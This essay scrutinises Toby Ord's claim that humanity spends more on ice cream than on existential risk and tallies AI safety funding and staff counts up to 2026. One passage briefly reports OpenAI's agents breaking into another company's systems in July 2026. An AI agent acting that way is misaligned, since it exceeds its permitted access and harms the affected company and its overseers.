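In the second chapter, Ord concedes that spending on existential risk is hard to measure, but he is confident that humanity spends more each year on ice cream than "on ensuring that the technologies we develop do not destroy us". This wording covers dangers that people create, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI, but not asteroids or supervolcanoes.

The $60 billion figure comes from IMARC, a firm that sells market research. Such estimates depend on what the firm counts as ice cream and whether it includes parlours as well as shops. But Ord's claim would still hold even if the true figure were half as large.

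For the other side of the comparison, Ord counted money spent with the aim of reducing existential risk, which he considered the simplest definition. In the endnote he estimates this at around $100 million a year. He doesn't list the organisations or programmes behind the total, so readers can't check it item by item.

Later in the book he gives an upper limit, writing that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of gross world product, the value of everything it produces in a year, on prevention. That product was about $86 trillion in 2018, so the limit is about $860 million. The world therefore spent at least 70 times as much on ice cream, or 60 times as much if the limit is rounded up to $1 billion. With the endnote's figure of $100 million, the ratio is 600 to one.

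The difference affects one of Ord's recommendations. He suggests raising the spending by at least a factor of 100, so that it overtakes ice cream. A hundredfold increase from $860 million gives $86 billion, which is enough. From $100 million, Ord's own best estimate, it gives only $10 billion, a sixth of the ice-cream market, so the spending would have to rise about 600-fold. That is still consistent with his wording, "at least".

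He gave an even lower figure in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), saying that the community working on existential risk spent "some small number of millions of dollars per year". This was a passing remark, and it may cover fewer people than the endnote does. On any of these figures, humanity spends far more on ice cream, but how many times more is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

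### Adding nuclear, pandemic and climate spending

Plenty of money goes to work that makes a global catastrophe less likely but isn't aimed at existential risk. In the endnote, Ord gives the example of the United States government's spending on biosecurity, which was about $1.6 billion a year. He thought only a small part of this concerned the very worst pandemics.

Spending to reduce nuclear risk is harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours has used a range of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which implies an average of about $4 billion. The amount spent on preventing the worst outcomes may be far smaller. The US State Department bureau that handled arms control had a budget of $31.2 million in 2013.

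The table below starts with Ord's definition and then widens it. The generous version uses the top of the nuclear range and an assumed global biosecurity spend of five times the US figure. The figures come from different years between 2016 and 2022, so the ratios are rough.

| What counts as preventing existential risk | Total per year | Against $60 billion of ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Spending aimed at existential risk, by Ord's estimate | $0.1 billion | Ice cream leads 600 to 1 |
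| The same spending, at Ord's ceiling | $0.86 billion | Ice cream leads 70 to 1 |
| The ceiling, plus US biosecurity and $4 billion on nuclear risk | $6.5 billion | Ice cream leads 9 to 1 |
| The ceiling, plus generous figures for biosecurity and nuclear risk | $19 billion | Ice cream leads 3 to 1 |
| The $6.5 billion, plus 13% of climate spending | About $60 billion | Level |
| The $6.5 billion, plus all climate spending | About $406 billion | Ice cream trails 1 to 7 |

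Ord reaches the same conclusion in the endnote. He writes that, leaving out climate change, total spending on biosecurity, natural risks, AI and nuclear war is still well below spending on ice cream, and that the part focused on existential risk is less than a tenth of it. Including climate change would put the total above ice cream, since the estimate he cites for climate spending is around $400 billion a year, more than six times the ice-cream market.

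One way to make the claim fail without including climate money is to count all spending on nuclear weapons as spending on survival. Countries with nuclear weapons spent $82.9 billion on them in 2022, and supporters of deterrence believe that the weapons prevent war between great powers. But it would be strange to count this money as spending on survival, because the same weapons create the danger of nuclear war.

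### Should spending count by its aim or by its effect?

Ord gives two reasons for leaving out climate spending. Most of the $400 billion pays for renewable energy, and much of that money would otherwise have gone into building fossil-fuel power stations, so the extra cost of protecting the climate is lower than the total. He also thinks that most of the existential risk from climate change comes from extreme warming, so it is unclear how much the average dollar of climate spending reduces that risk.

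On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Spencer Greenberg asked Ord what share of its resources humanity should devote to its long-term future. Ord replied that even the current amount "depends on how you slice it up". He said that scientists had done almost no research on warming above six degrees, where he thought most of the existential risk lay, and that it would be unfair to count all climate money as money for existential risk. He added that spending on ice cream would be higher on "any reasonable accounting".

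The two reasons justify a large discount, but not counting climate spending as zero. A wind farm that replaces a coal plant cuts emissions by the same amount whether its owners were worried about six degrees of warming, two degrees or the price of coal, and lower emissions make extreme warming less likely. Counting spending by its effect therefore means including some fraction of the $400 billion, and about 13% would match spending on ice cream. Whether the right fraction is 1% or 20% depends on climate science and on what people would have built anyway. Neither is unreasonable, so Ord's "any reasonable accounting" is too strong.

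Ord's own theory makes the boundary harder to maintain. In the same interview he describes "existential risk factors", which make existential risks more likely without being existential risks themselves. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that if the world were certain to avoid one for the next century, the chance of an existential catastrophe would drop from about 16% to about 14.5%. That drop is larger than the risk he assigns to asteroids, supervolcanoes and all other natural causes combined. On that view, an embassy that helps two great powers avoid a war does more for humanity's survival than an asteroid survey, though hardly any diplomats would say they work on existential risk. Counting spending by its effect would include part of what the world spends on diplomacy, as well as part of what it spends on clean energy.

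There is still a good argument for counting spending by its aim. Ord wants to know how much deliberate attention humanity gives to its own survival, and money spent for other reasons doesn't measure that. Those other reasons also determine what the money is spent on. Governments direct climate budgets at the harms they expect, which may be why so few researchers had studied the extreme cases. A reader who accepts this argument should also accept the ice-cream claim, as long as it is stated with its definition.

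### The comparison since 2018

Ice cream sales have probably grown at about the pace of the world economy. Sales of $60 billion were 0.07% of gross world product in 2018. The same share of world output in 2025, which was roughly $117 trillion, would be about $80 billion.

Spending aimed at existential risk has grown much faster in percentage terms, mostly because of AI safety, but it started from a very small base. If it has risen tenfold from Ord's $100 million, the world still spends 80 times as much on ice cream. It would have had to rise about 800-fold to match ice cream spending.

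The narrow claim is still safe to make in 2026, but climate spending has made it harder to defend the broader claim that humanity spends less on everything that protects its future than it does on ice cream. The Climate Policy Initiative, which tracks this spending, counted about $1.9 trillion for 2023. The ice-cream market now equals about 4% of that sum, compared with 15% of the $400 billion in Ord's endnote.

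### How the definition got lost

Ord explains in the introduction why the definition is in an endnote. He wanted a wide readership, so he was "ruthless" in removing jargon, needless detail and defensive qualifications, and he wrote the endnotes and appendices for readers who wanted them. This is a sensible way to write a popular book. But he also promised to present the key points even where they cut against his story. The exclusion of $400 billion in climate spending is arguably such a point, and readers who skip the endnotes would not know about it.

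The press repeated the sentence within weeks of publication. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) named nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and out-of-control AI as the greatest dangers. It said that efforts against such risks "amount to little", and gave the ice-cream line as Ord's estimate. A reader would naturally assume that the estimate covered all four dangers, which would make it false, because spending on climate change alone was several times larger than spending on ice cream.

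The wording also changed in the retelling. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), humanity spends "fewer resources as a species" on preventing an existential catastrophe than on ice cream. "Resources" could include working hours, land and political effort, which Ord had not measured. The article also referred to a broader range of dangers, since the book's sentence was only about technologies that people develop.

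Ord himself used a short version of the comparison in talks, and opened his seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative with it, according to Lacey's *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*. That version referred to "securing our long-term potential", which is broader than the book's wording and could easily include climate policy, diplomacy or even schools. Lacey, an intern at the organisation, called the comparison a "stunning fact" but gave no figures for either side.

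Lacey also changes Ord's target. In the book, the first goal is to spend more on preventing humanity's destruction than on ice cream, and 1% of gross world product is a possible longer-term goal. Lacey describes Ord as suggesting that the world start at 1%, which in 2018 would have been about $860 billion, or fourteen times the ice-cream market. Lacey presents Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, but it covers every kind of existential catastrophe.

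### The bioweapons treaty and the McDonald's

In a second food comparison in *The Precipice*, Ord writes that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, has an annual budget of $1.4 million. This is less than the budget of an average McDonald's restaurant, which he puts at $2.8 million in an endnote. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) includes the comparison in a list of 16 surprising or important facts from the book and adds that the convention had "just four employees".

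The $2.8 million is a cost, so it is fair to compare it with a budget. The figure can be derived from McDonald's accounts. In 2018 the company spent about $8.3 billion running the restaurants it operated itself, which averaged roughly 2,950 over the year, or about $2.8 million per restaurant. The same restaurants had sales of about $3.4 million each, so a comparison with sales would have looked more dramatic but been less fair.

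These company-run restaurants are not quite typical, because independent owners run more than nine in ten McDonald's outlets. The independently owned outlets had average sales of about $2.5 million in 2018 and presumably cost less than that to run. Their running costs would have to be below $1.4 million to overturn Ord's claim, which is unlikely with sales of that size. By 2023 the average cost of running a company-run restaurant had risen to about $3.9 million, and the treaty's budget would have had to nearly triple since 2019 to match it. In 2022 the treaty's member states agreed to add only one post to the office that supports it.

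If anything, the budget figure makes the treaty look better funded than it was. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* (2017) reports that some member states had not paid their contributions, which put the meetings and the three-person support office at risk. The ambassadors of Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had to write to the other members to ask for the money. The situation had improved somewhat by late April 2017, but the office couldn't plan far ahead when a few late payments might close it.

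The McDonald's comparison is accurate, but it covers only one small office. The treaty has no inspectors, and its members are responsible for enforcing the ban in their own countries. The United States spent $1.6 billion on biosecurity, more than a thousand times the treaty's budget. Using that budget as a measure of the world's whole effort against biological weapons would therefore understate the effort at least a thousandfold.

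A similar institution is a more informative comparison than a restaurant. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the equivalent treaty on chemical weapons and does send inspectors to factories, had a budget of about €70 million in 2019, more than fifty times that of the biological treaty. Since the two treaties have similar purposes, the difference suggests that governments have neglected the biological one, or at least never agreed to give it the same powers.

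### Billions on capabilities, tens of millions on safety

For AI, Ord compares tens of millions of dollars for safety with billions for something less trivial than ice cream. The safety figure covers only work on existential risk from advanced AI, not work on problems such as biased algorithms or unreliable self-driving cars. In the endnote, Ord starts from an estimate of about $9 million for 2017, allows for growth since then, and estimates $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

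The figure for capabilities is much rougher. It rests on an estimate by IDC, a market-research company, that businesses and governments would spend about $36 billion on AI hardware, software and services in 2019. That total includes purchases that pay for little or no research, such as a bank buying a fraud-detection system. Ord says a significant amount of the money goes towards improving capabilities, but he doesn't estimate how much.

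If a tenth of the $36 billion went to capabilities, that would be $3.6 billion, or between 72 and 360 times the spending on safety. If half did, it would be between 360 and 1,800 times. Ord's "billions" fits both cases, and he sensibly avoided giving a ratio. Calculating one requires choosing a share of the market, which he never supplied, and a point within a safety estimate whose upper end is five times its lower end.

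## How was spending on AI safety counted?

Ord's starting figure for AI safety spending, $9 million, was a forecast for 2017 made in February of that year. Sebastian Farquhar wrote it for the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, and it also appeared as a guest post on AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. The totals were $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did nearly all the work. Farquhar left out mainstream computer science that might prove useful, such as research on verifying that software does what it should, because its relevance was hard to judge and its budgets hard to find. He also left out policy work on AI that existed at the time.

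### Inside the 2017 spreadsheet

The spreadsheet behind these totals mixes published budgets with guesses. MIRI's main entry for 2016, $1.75 million, comes from its fundraising page. Each company entry is an estimate of how many people worked on safety, multiplied by roughly $300,000 per person, including overheads and computing.

The spreadsheet lists $450,000 for OpenAI in 2016, at a rate of $300,000 per full-time researcher. This assumes that one researcher worked on safety full-time and another half-time, according to the note beside the entry. Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, is listed at $150,000 for the equivalent of one half-time researcher. The $1 million for DeepMind is a loose estimate based on one existing researcher and three new hires. These three entries make up about a quarter of the 2016 total, and one more or one fewer safety researcher would have changed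 that total by almost 5%.

The note on DeepMind's programme cites a personal conversation with "Toby" as its source. If this was Toby Ord, who visited the company nearly every week, he was the source for part of the figure he later cited.

Farquhar also had to estimate when university projects spent their grants. Most of them had grants from the Future of Life Institute, awarded in 2015, and he wanted to count money when researchers used it rather than when a donor announced it. He assumed that every project spent nothing in 2015, 37% of its grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, so a $100,000 grant adds $37,000 to the 2016 total. This is a sensible way to measure a year's work, but most later counts did not use it.

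The spreadsheet has some visible errors. It lists $150,000 for OpenAI in 2015, although the company's founders only announced it that December. The AI Impacts post refers to more than 50 organisations with safety programmes in 2016, but the spreadsheet has 45 entries and several organisations appear more than once. There are also three different totals for 2017. A table in one version of the post gives $9.09 million, excluding the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills and whose budget Farquhar did not yet know. A chart heading gives $10.5 million. The spreadsheet's entries, including a guess of $1 million for the centre, add up to about $10.1 million.

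None of this matters much when the true figure is uncertain by more than a million dollars, and Farquhar called the 2017 data "a very loose guess". McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* left out that warning. It reported that the post had estimated 2017 spending at about $9 million, and did not mention that this was a forecast.

Farquhar cautioned that, because of differences in pay, a researcher who moved from a thinly funded non-profit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much in his model, even if the research did not improve. Several people made such moves in 2016, so some of that year's doubling in spending went to the same people doing similar work.

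### From budgets to grants

As the field grew, people began to estimate spending by adding up what donors gave instead of asking each organisation what it spent. 80,000 Hours used the grant database of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Its estimate for 2020 was about $50 million, the top of Ord's range for that year.

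Some of the rise from $9 million in 2017 to $40 million in 2019 comes from the change in method. A grant database usually records a whole grant in the year the donor makes it. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $11 million to Russell's centre at Berkeley to spend over five years. Farquhar's method would have spread that money over the five years, whereas a count of grants puts all of it in 2021.

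McAleese also worked from grant records, and in January 2025 updated the overview with a total of $111.2 million for 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of this. Another $13.2 million came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The rest included $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from an OpenAI grant programme. McAleese counted only work on risks from advanced AI, so the total excludes research on privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs. Where a fund supported several causes, McAleese estimated how much went to AI, which for SFF was $13.2 million out of $19.86 million.

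A reader of the overview had earlier projected $189 million for the same year. This included $30 million for safety teams at AI companies and $20 million for a British government taskforce, neither of which is in McAleese's total. Without them, the projection was $139 million, a quarter more than McAleese counted. Most of the remaining difference came from the Future of Life Institute. The reader started from a $600 million gift of cryptocurrency, assumed the institute could sell it for half that, and spread the proceeds over ten years to get $30 million a year. The reader suspected that the institute was spending less, and wrote that it didn't seem to know how to spend its money. McAleese estimated $5 million, based on the institute's announced grant programmes.

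### The 2026 table of funders

The most complete recent list of donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where people post projects and donors fund them in public. The bulletin's table, last updated on 1 November 2026, has no totals, but its rows add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
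|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | The funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's guess from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit that covers several causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A target in a job advertisement |
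| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Mostly estimates and part-year figures |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

The 2025 column is based mainly on published grants, while much of the 2026 column describes plans. The four rows below Coefficient Giving's add up to $650 million, more than a third of the total, and are based on targets, limits and guesses.

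The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the least reliable of any large funder's. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and computer security and AI's impact on young people as well as the safety of AI models. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Manifund nearly doubled the $130 million to allow for further grants. That may turn out to be right, but nobody can yet say how much of the money will pay for AI safety research.

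The estimate for Longview, which mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, shows how much a figure could depend on its source. The summer version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) used a running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling the increase gave about $350 million for the whole year. By November, Manifund had switched to the $200 million target from the hiring materials. This change of source lowered the expected total by $150 million, though Longview may not have changed its plans.

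Several rows cover more than AI safety. Macroscopic's limit of $100 million includes animal welfare. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reviewed the websites of the 89 organisations that SFF recommended in 2025 and found that about 86% of the money went to AI. That makes SFF's contribution roughly $30 million instead of $35 million.

Some dollars may be counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds most of Coefficient Giving's work, also put $29 million into SFF's 2026 round. Manifund thinks such double counting makes little difference to the overall picture, and a rough check supports this. Removing Moskovitz's $29 million and every dollar in the 2026 rows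 for BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons (a new pooled fund) and the Transformative AI Fund, as if all of it were counted elsewhere, would cut the total by $97 million, or about 5%. Money that Longview's clients give through other funds could add to the overlap, but Longview does not publish enough to show how much.

A bigger problem is that the 2026 total mixes commitments with spending. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking says it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical safety, security and building up the field, not counting biosecurity grants. The commitments include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. If both spend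 at an even rate, about $58 million of that $138 million will pay for their first year. By Farquhar's method, the total for work done in 2026 would be well below $1.85 billion, and the rest would count towards 2027 and 2028.

Someone who repeated McAleese's method in 2026 would have made the opposite error, undercounting spending. By November, Coefficient Giving's public database listed about $287 million of grants for the year across its two relevant funds, although the organisation had committed $352 million in August alone. The database omitted the organisation's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution.

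Manifund also runs Trace, a database that tracked $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November, with dated grants going back to 2007 (Manifund, 2026). Manifund warns that AI did most of the sorting by cause and may have made mistakes, and that the database includes best guesses for funders that publish nothing. Individual grants account for only 9% of the $47 million that the database lists for the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

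### Safety teams inside companies

Manifund's table has no row for safety researchers at AI companies. McAleese tried to estimate what four companies' safety teams would cost if they were non-profits. McAleese multiplied the size of each team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover computing, offices and benefits. With 5 to 20 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind, 10 to 40 at Anthropic and 5 to 15 at a start-up called Conjecture, the estimate was $32 million a year, with a range from $19 million to $54 million.

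McAleese considered this estimate conservative because companies probably spend much more on computing than non-profits do. The estimate also went out of date. It stayed the same between the version with 2023 data and the January 2025 update, while McAleese raised the overview's figure for investment in Anthropic from $1.5 billion to more than $7 billion.

Pay alone would make the old figure far too low today. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that some people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a big AI company. Paying a hundred such people $2 million each would cost $200 million, before any spending on computers. That is six times McAleese's estimate for all four companies, for only slightly more researchers than the 95 at the top of the old range.

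The companies don't publish a figure that would settle how much they spend on safety, and it isn't obvious which spending such a figure would include. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work both benefits the public and has commercial value.

Company support for outside researchers is easier to count, and much smaller. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, a joint fund set up by leading AI developers and philanthropists in late 2023 had over $10 million. The fund now appears to be winding down. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing time for safety and security research, which it valued at $250 million over five years. At that valuation, the promise would add $50 million a year to the total, though it may cost Nvidia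 less.

### Governments and universities

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. The government did not say how many years the money would cover, so the reader who entered $20 million in the rival table was guessing that it would last about six years. Counting the full £100 million as annual spending would have added more to the 2024 total than McAleese counted from all sources combined.

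The institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for outside research, but some of this comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of the funders in Manifund's table. Adding the whole project as government money would count those contributions twice. The American programme that McAleese included has the same problem on a smaller scale, because Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation announced for 2023 and 2024.

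Estimates for universities vary the most. In McAleese's model, their contribution ranges from $220,000 to $64 million a year, not counting work funded by effective altruist donors. The low end counts only academics connected with effective altruism, and the high end includes others whose work is relevant. McAleese settled on about $1 million, plus the National Science Foundation's programme. According to another estimate cited in the overview, academia contributed roughly as much as the whole effective altruism movement, even after heavily discounting research that is only loosely related. The argument is that universities do so much work on making AI systems reliable and understandable that even a small share of it is a lot.

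Public announcements often widen the range. In 2022 Britain's research funding agency announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, in areas that included health, farming, defence and "responsible and trustworthy AI". The last area overlaps with safety research, but the agency did not say how much of the money would go to that area.

### Has Anthropic's share listing brought new money?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. So far the listing has led to very large promises but no announced wave of AI safety grants. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of future giving. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and Anthropic will add roughly $53 billion to match them. At $95 a share, the fund, the employee pledges and the match were worth about $156 billion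 in total. The seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but these pledges are not legally binding.

According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and non-profits are not counting on immediate gifts. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of their shares. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give the donor a tax deduction at once but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity.

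No one has said how much of the money will go to AI safety. Anthropic suggests that its fund might donate large sums to traditional non-profits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Canelakes lists gifts already under way, including $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco area and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in non-profits. The gift closest to AI safety is $40 million in 2026 for Public First Action, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards. This gift would count as safety spending only if the count included advocacy as well as research.

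Even 1% of the $156 billion would add about $1.6 billion to the totals, nearly as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. But the money would probably arrive over many years, and the amount depends on Anthropic's share price.

### How much of the growth is real?

Put side by side, the estimates suggest that spending on AI safety grew about a thousandfold in twelve years.

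| Year | Estimate | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | AI Impacts | Budgets of organisations focused on superintelligence |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | AI Impacts | The same |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | AI Impacts | The same |
| 2017 | $9–10.5 million | AI Impacts | A forecast of the same |
| 2019 | $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Effective altruist spending, from grant records |
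| 2020 | $10–50 million | Ord | Work on existential risk from AI |
| 2020 | $50 million | 80,000 Hours | Work on catastrophic risk from AI |
| 2024 | $111 million | McAleese's overview | Grants for work on advanced AI |
| 2025 | $566 million | Manifund | Grants from a longer list of funders |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | Manifund | Expected grants and commitments |

The fivefold jump between 2024 and 2025 is the most misleading step, and much of it comes from counting Coefficient Giving's grants differently in the two years. The organisation has published two figures for 2024. The CEO's letter gives $46 million for technical AI safety alone, and the September 2026 post gives $168 million for technical safety, security and building up the field. McAleese's $63.6 million lies between them. Manifund's $409 million for 2025 is the total of everything in two of the organisation's funds. Going from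 McAleese's figure to Manifund's makes Coefficient Giving's spending look more than six times as large in a single year. By the organisation's own broader definition, it roughly doubled, from $168 million to $351 million, and technical safety grants alone rose from $46 million to $157 million.

Even the direction of change is wrong in SFF's row. The row seems to show giving nearly tripling, from McAleese's $13.2 million for 2024 to Manifund's $35 million for 2025, but SFF's own chart shows its giving across all causes falling from $41 million to $35 million.

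A fairer comparison uses the same funders and definitions in both years. Based on Coefficient Giving's broader figures, SFF's chart, and the amounts for Longview, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, giving roughly doubled, from about $245 million in 2024 to about $453 million in 2025. The 2024 total includes $30 million for Longview, which is an upper limit because Longview more than doubled its giving the next year. The remaining factor of two to three in the apparent fivefold growth came from broader definitions and from funders that McAleese had not listed.

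Most of the growth in 2026 looks real, because the same people compiled both columns of Manifund's table. Coefficient Giving's commitments nearly tripled by its own definition, and the OpenAI Foundation was a new donor. But the table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which had already distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so adding up the rows counts its 2025 giving as zero.

The 2014 figure is also too low by later standards, because Farquhar left out work that a broader count would include. The thousandfold growth is therefore an overstatement, but growth remains large after any reasonable correction. Even if the true 2014 total was ten times Farquhar's, and only half of the expected $1.85 billion reached researchers in 2026, spending would still have grown about fiftyfold.

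In 2020, Ord described spending as "tens of millions of dollars", which was out of date by 2024 even on McAleese's narrow count. Repeating the $111 million figure in 2026 would understate Manifund's expected total by a factor of about 17, partly because donors gave more and partly because Manifund's count was broader.

### A few donors

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025 and expects to supply 54% in 2026. Its main funders are Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, but other donors are becoming more important. They provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that it directed across all causes in 2025. Tallinn is the next largest individual donor, with $34 million in SFF's 2026 round and a conditional promise of $10 million to Lightcone Commons. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted in the summer that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation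 had been in the field for a long time. Public alarm about AI had not yet produced many large new donors.

AI safety organisations have already seen the risk of depending on a single fortune. The FTX Future Fund, paid for by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, promised about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and many organisations had to return money.

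Redwood Research helped to investigate OpenAI after the company's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. It is supported by a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which is more than SFF gave in all of 2025. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the next danger will come from AI shares. If future grants come mainly from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, a fall in the value of those shares would cut the budget for checking the companies, and a donor might hesitate to fund research that could cause such a fall. Coefficient Giving has tried to limit this conflict. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving and the foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna now donate by default any stakes they acquire in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity.

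Few people decide where the money goes. Coefficient Giving's recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says a new member of its AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving wrote the post to attract applicants, but the lower figure is believable, since $1 billion divided among the 43 people on its AI grant teams is about $23 million each.

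Because there are so few funders, a change in one organisation's records can change the global estimate. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total in Coefficient Giving's public records for one of its funds fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff had moved some grants to other dates or categories. The $12 million difference is more than Farquhar expected the entire field to spend in 2017.

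## How many people work on AI safety, and how were they counted?

In the most complete published count, Stephen McAleese found the equivalent of about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Both figures mainly cover organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* roughly estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, which is a broader category.

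### Adding up staff

In 2022 McAleese listed every organisation known to work on AI safety, estimated how many full-time safety researchers each had, and added up the estimates. The best evidence was an organisation's own web page naming its researchers. If there wasn't one, McAleese asked people who worked there, searched for publications, or used staff estimates from LinkedIn. The count covered only work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI.

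A list of organisations misses people who don't belong to one. McAleese looked for them on the Alignment Forum, a website where people in the field publish research. A reader pointed out that several of the forum's most prominent authors already worked at listed organisations, so they had been counted twice. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and settled on about 80 additional people, including independent researchers, academics and trainees. They made up more than a quarter of the 300 technical researchers in the final total.

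The figure of 100 for non-technical researchers, who study subjects such as regulation and strategy, was weaker. One reader went through each organisation in an early version and argued that the total of 93 should be about 55. McAleese removed two organisations that had no full-time non-technical researchers and lowered the counts for some others, but kept the rounded total of 100.

That autumn, Benaich and Hogarth estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI laboratories. McAleese's estimate was also 300, but it covered the whole field and included about ten people each at OpenAI and DeepMind. Under the same definition of a safety researcher, both figures could be right only if almost nobody outside the large laboratories did technical safety research, which was plainly false. The match is a coincidence, so neither estimate confirms the other.

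### AI Watch and the estimate of 400

Until December 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500. That estimate relied on AI Watch, a database of people and organisations maintained by Issa Rice. A reader of McAleese's 2022 count found that several well-known researchers were missing from the database. Whole organisations, such as Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center, were apparently missing too.

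The database also includes many people who should not be counted. The version last updated in May 2023 lists 326 people at OpenAI, whatever their job, including Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who had both left years earlier. About 73% of the 7,982 positions have no end date, either because the person still held the position or because nobody recorded their departure. Contributors had labelled only 50 positions as technical research and left nearly all the others unsorted. They recorded 801 new positions for 2021 but only 397 for 2022, although the field was growing, which suggests that the records for 2022 were incomplete.

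To revise the 80,000 Hours estimate, Hilton looked at the number of staff and researchers at each organisation in AI Watch and judged how many were working directly on existential risk. Hilton then made two more estimates, one adapted from work by Gavin Leech and the other from McAleese's count. Leech assumed that a certain share of academic computer science is relevant, so that estimate includes university researchers whom lists of safety organisations miss.

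| Starting point | Technical safety (90% interval) | Governance and strategy (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's estimate | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's count | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| Geometric mean of the three | About 310 | About 107 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, and an unusually high number raises it less than it raises an ordinary average. Here the geometric mean is about 420, which Hilton published as 400, while an ordinary average would have been about 460. One of the three estimates came from McAleese, so the agreement between Hilton's 400 and McAleese's 400 is weaker evidence than it looks.

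Hilton excluded people still training for the field, and engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but were built for something else. The count of 400 also left out support staff. Hilton guessed that about 800 people worked in such complementary roles, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357. Including them would have tripled the total.

The exercise took about two days. Hilton thought further work would not change anyone's decisions, because the field would look highly neglected with either 300 or 400 people. The increase from 300 to 400 came from a better estimate and did not show that the field had grown.

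### The 2025 count

For the 2025 update, McAleese looked for organisations using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool from Google, then estimated staff numbers from the organisations' websites. The technical list has 70 entries and 645 full-time equivalents, 620 of them at organisations that were still active. The non-technical list, which includes governance and advocacy, has 45 organisations and 489 full-time equivalents. McAleese rounded the totals to 600 and 500.

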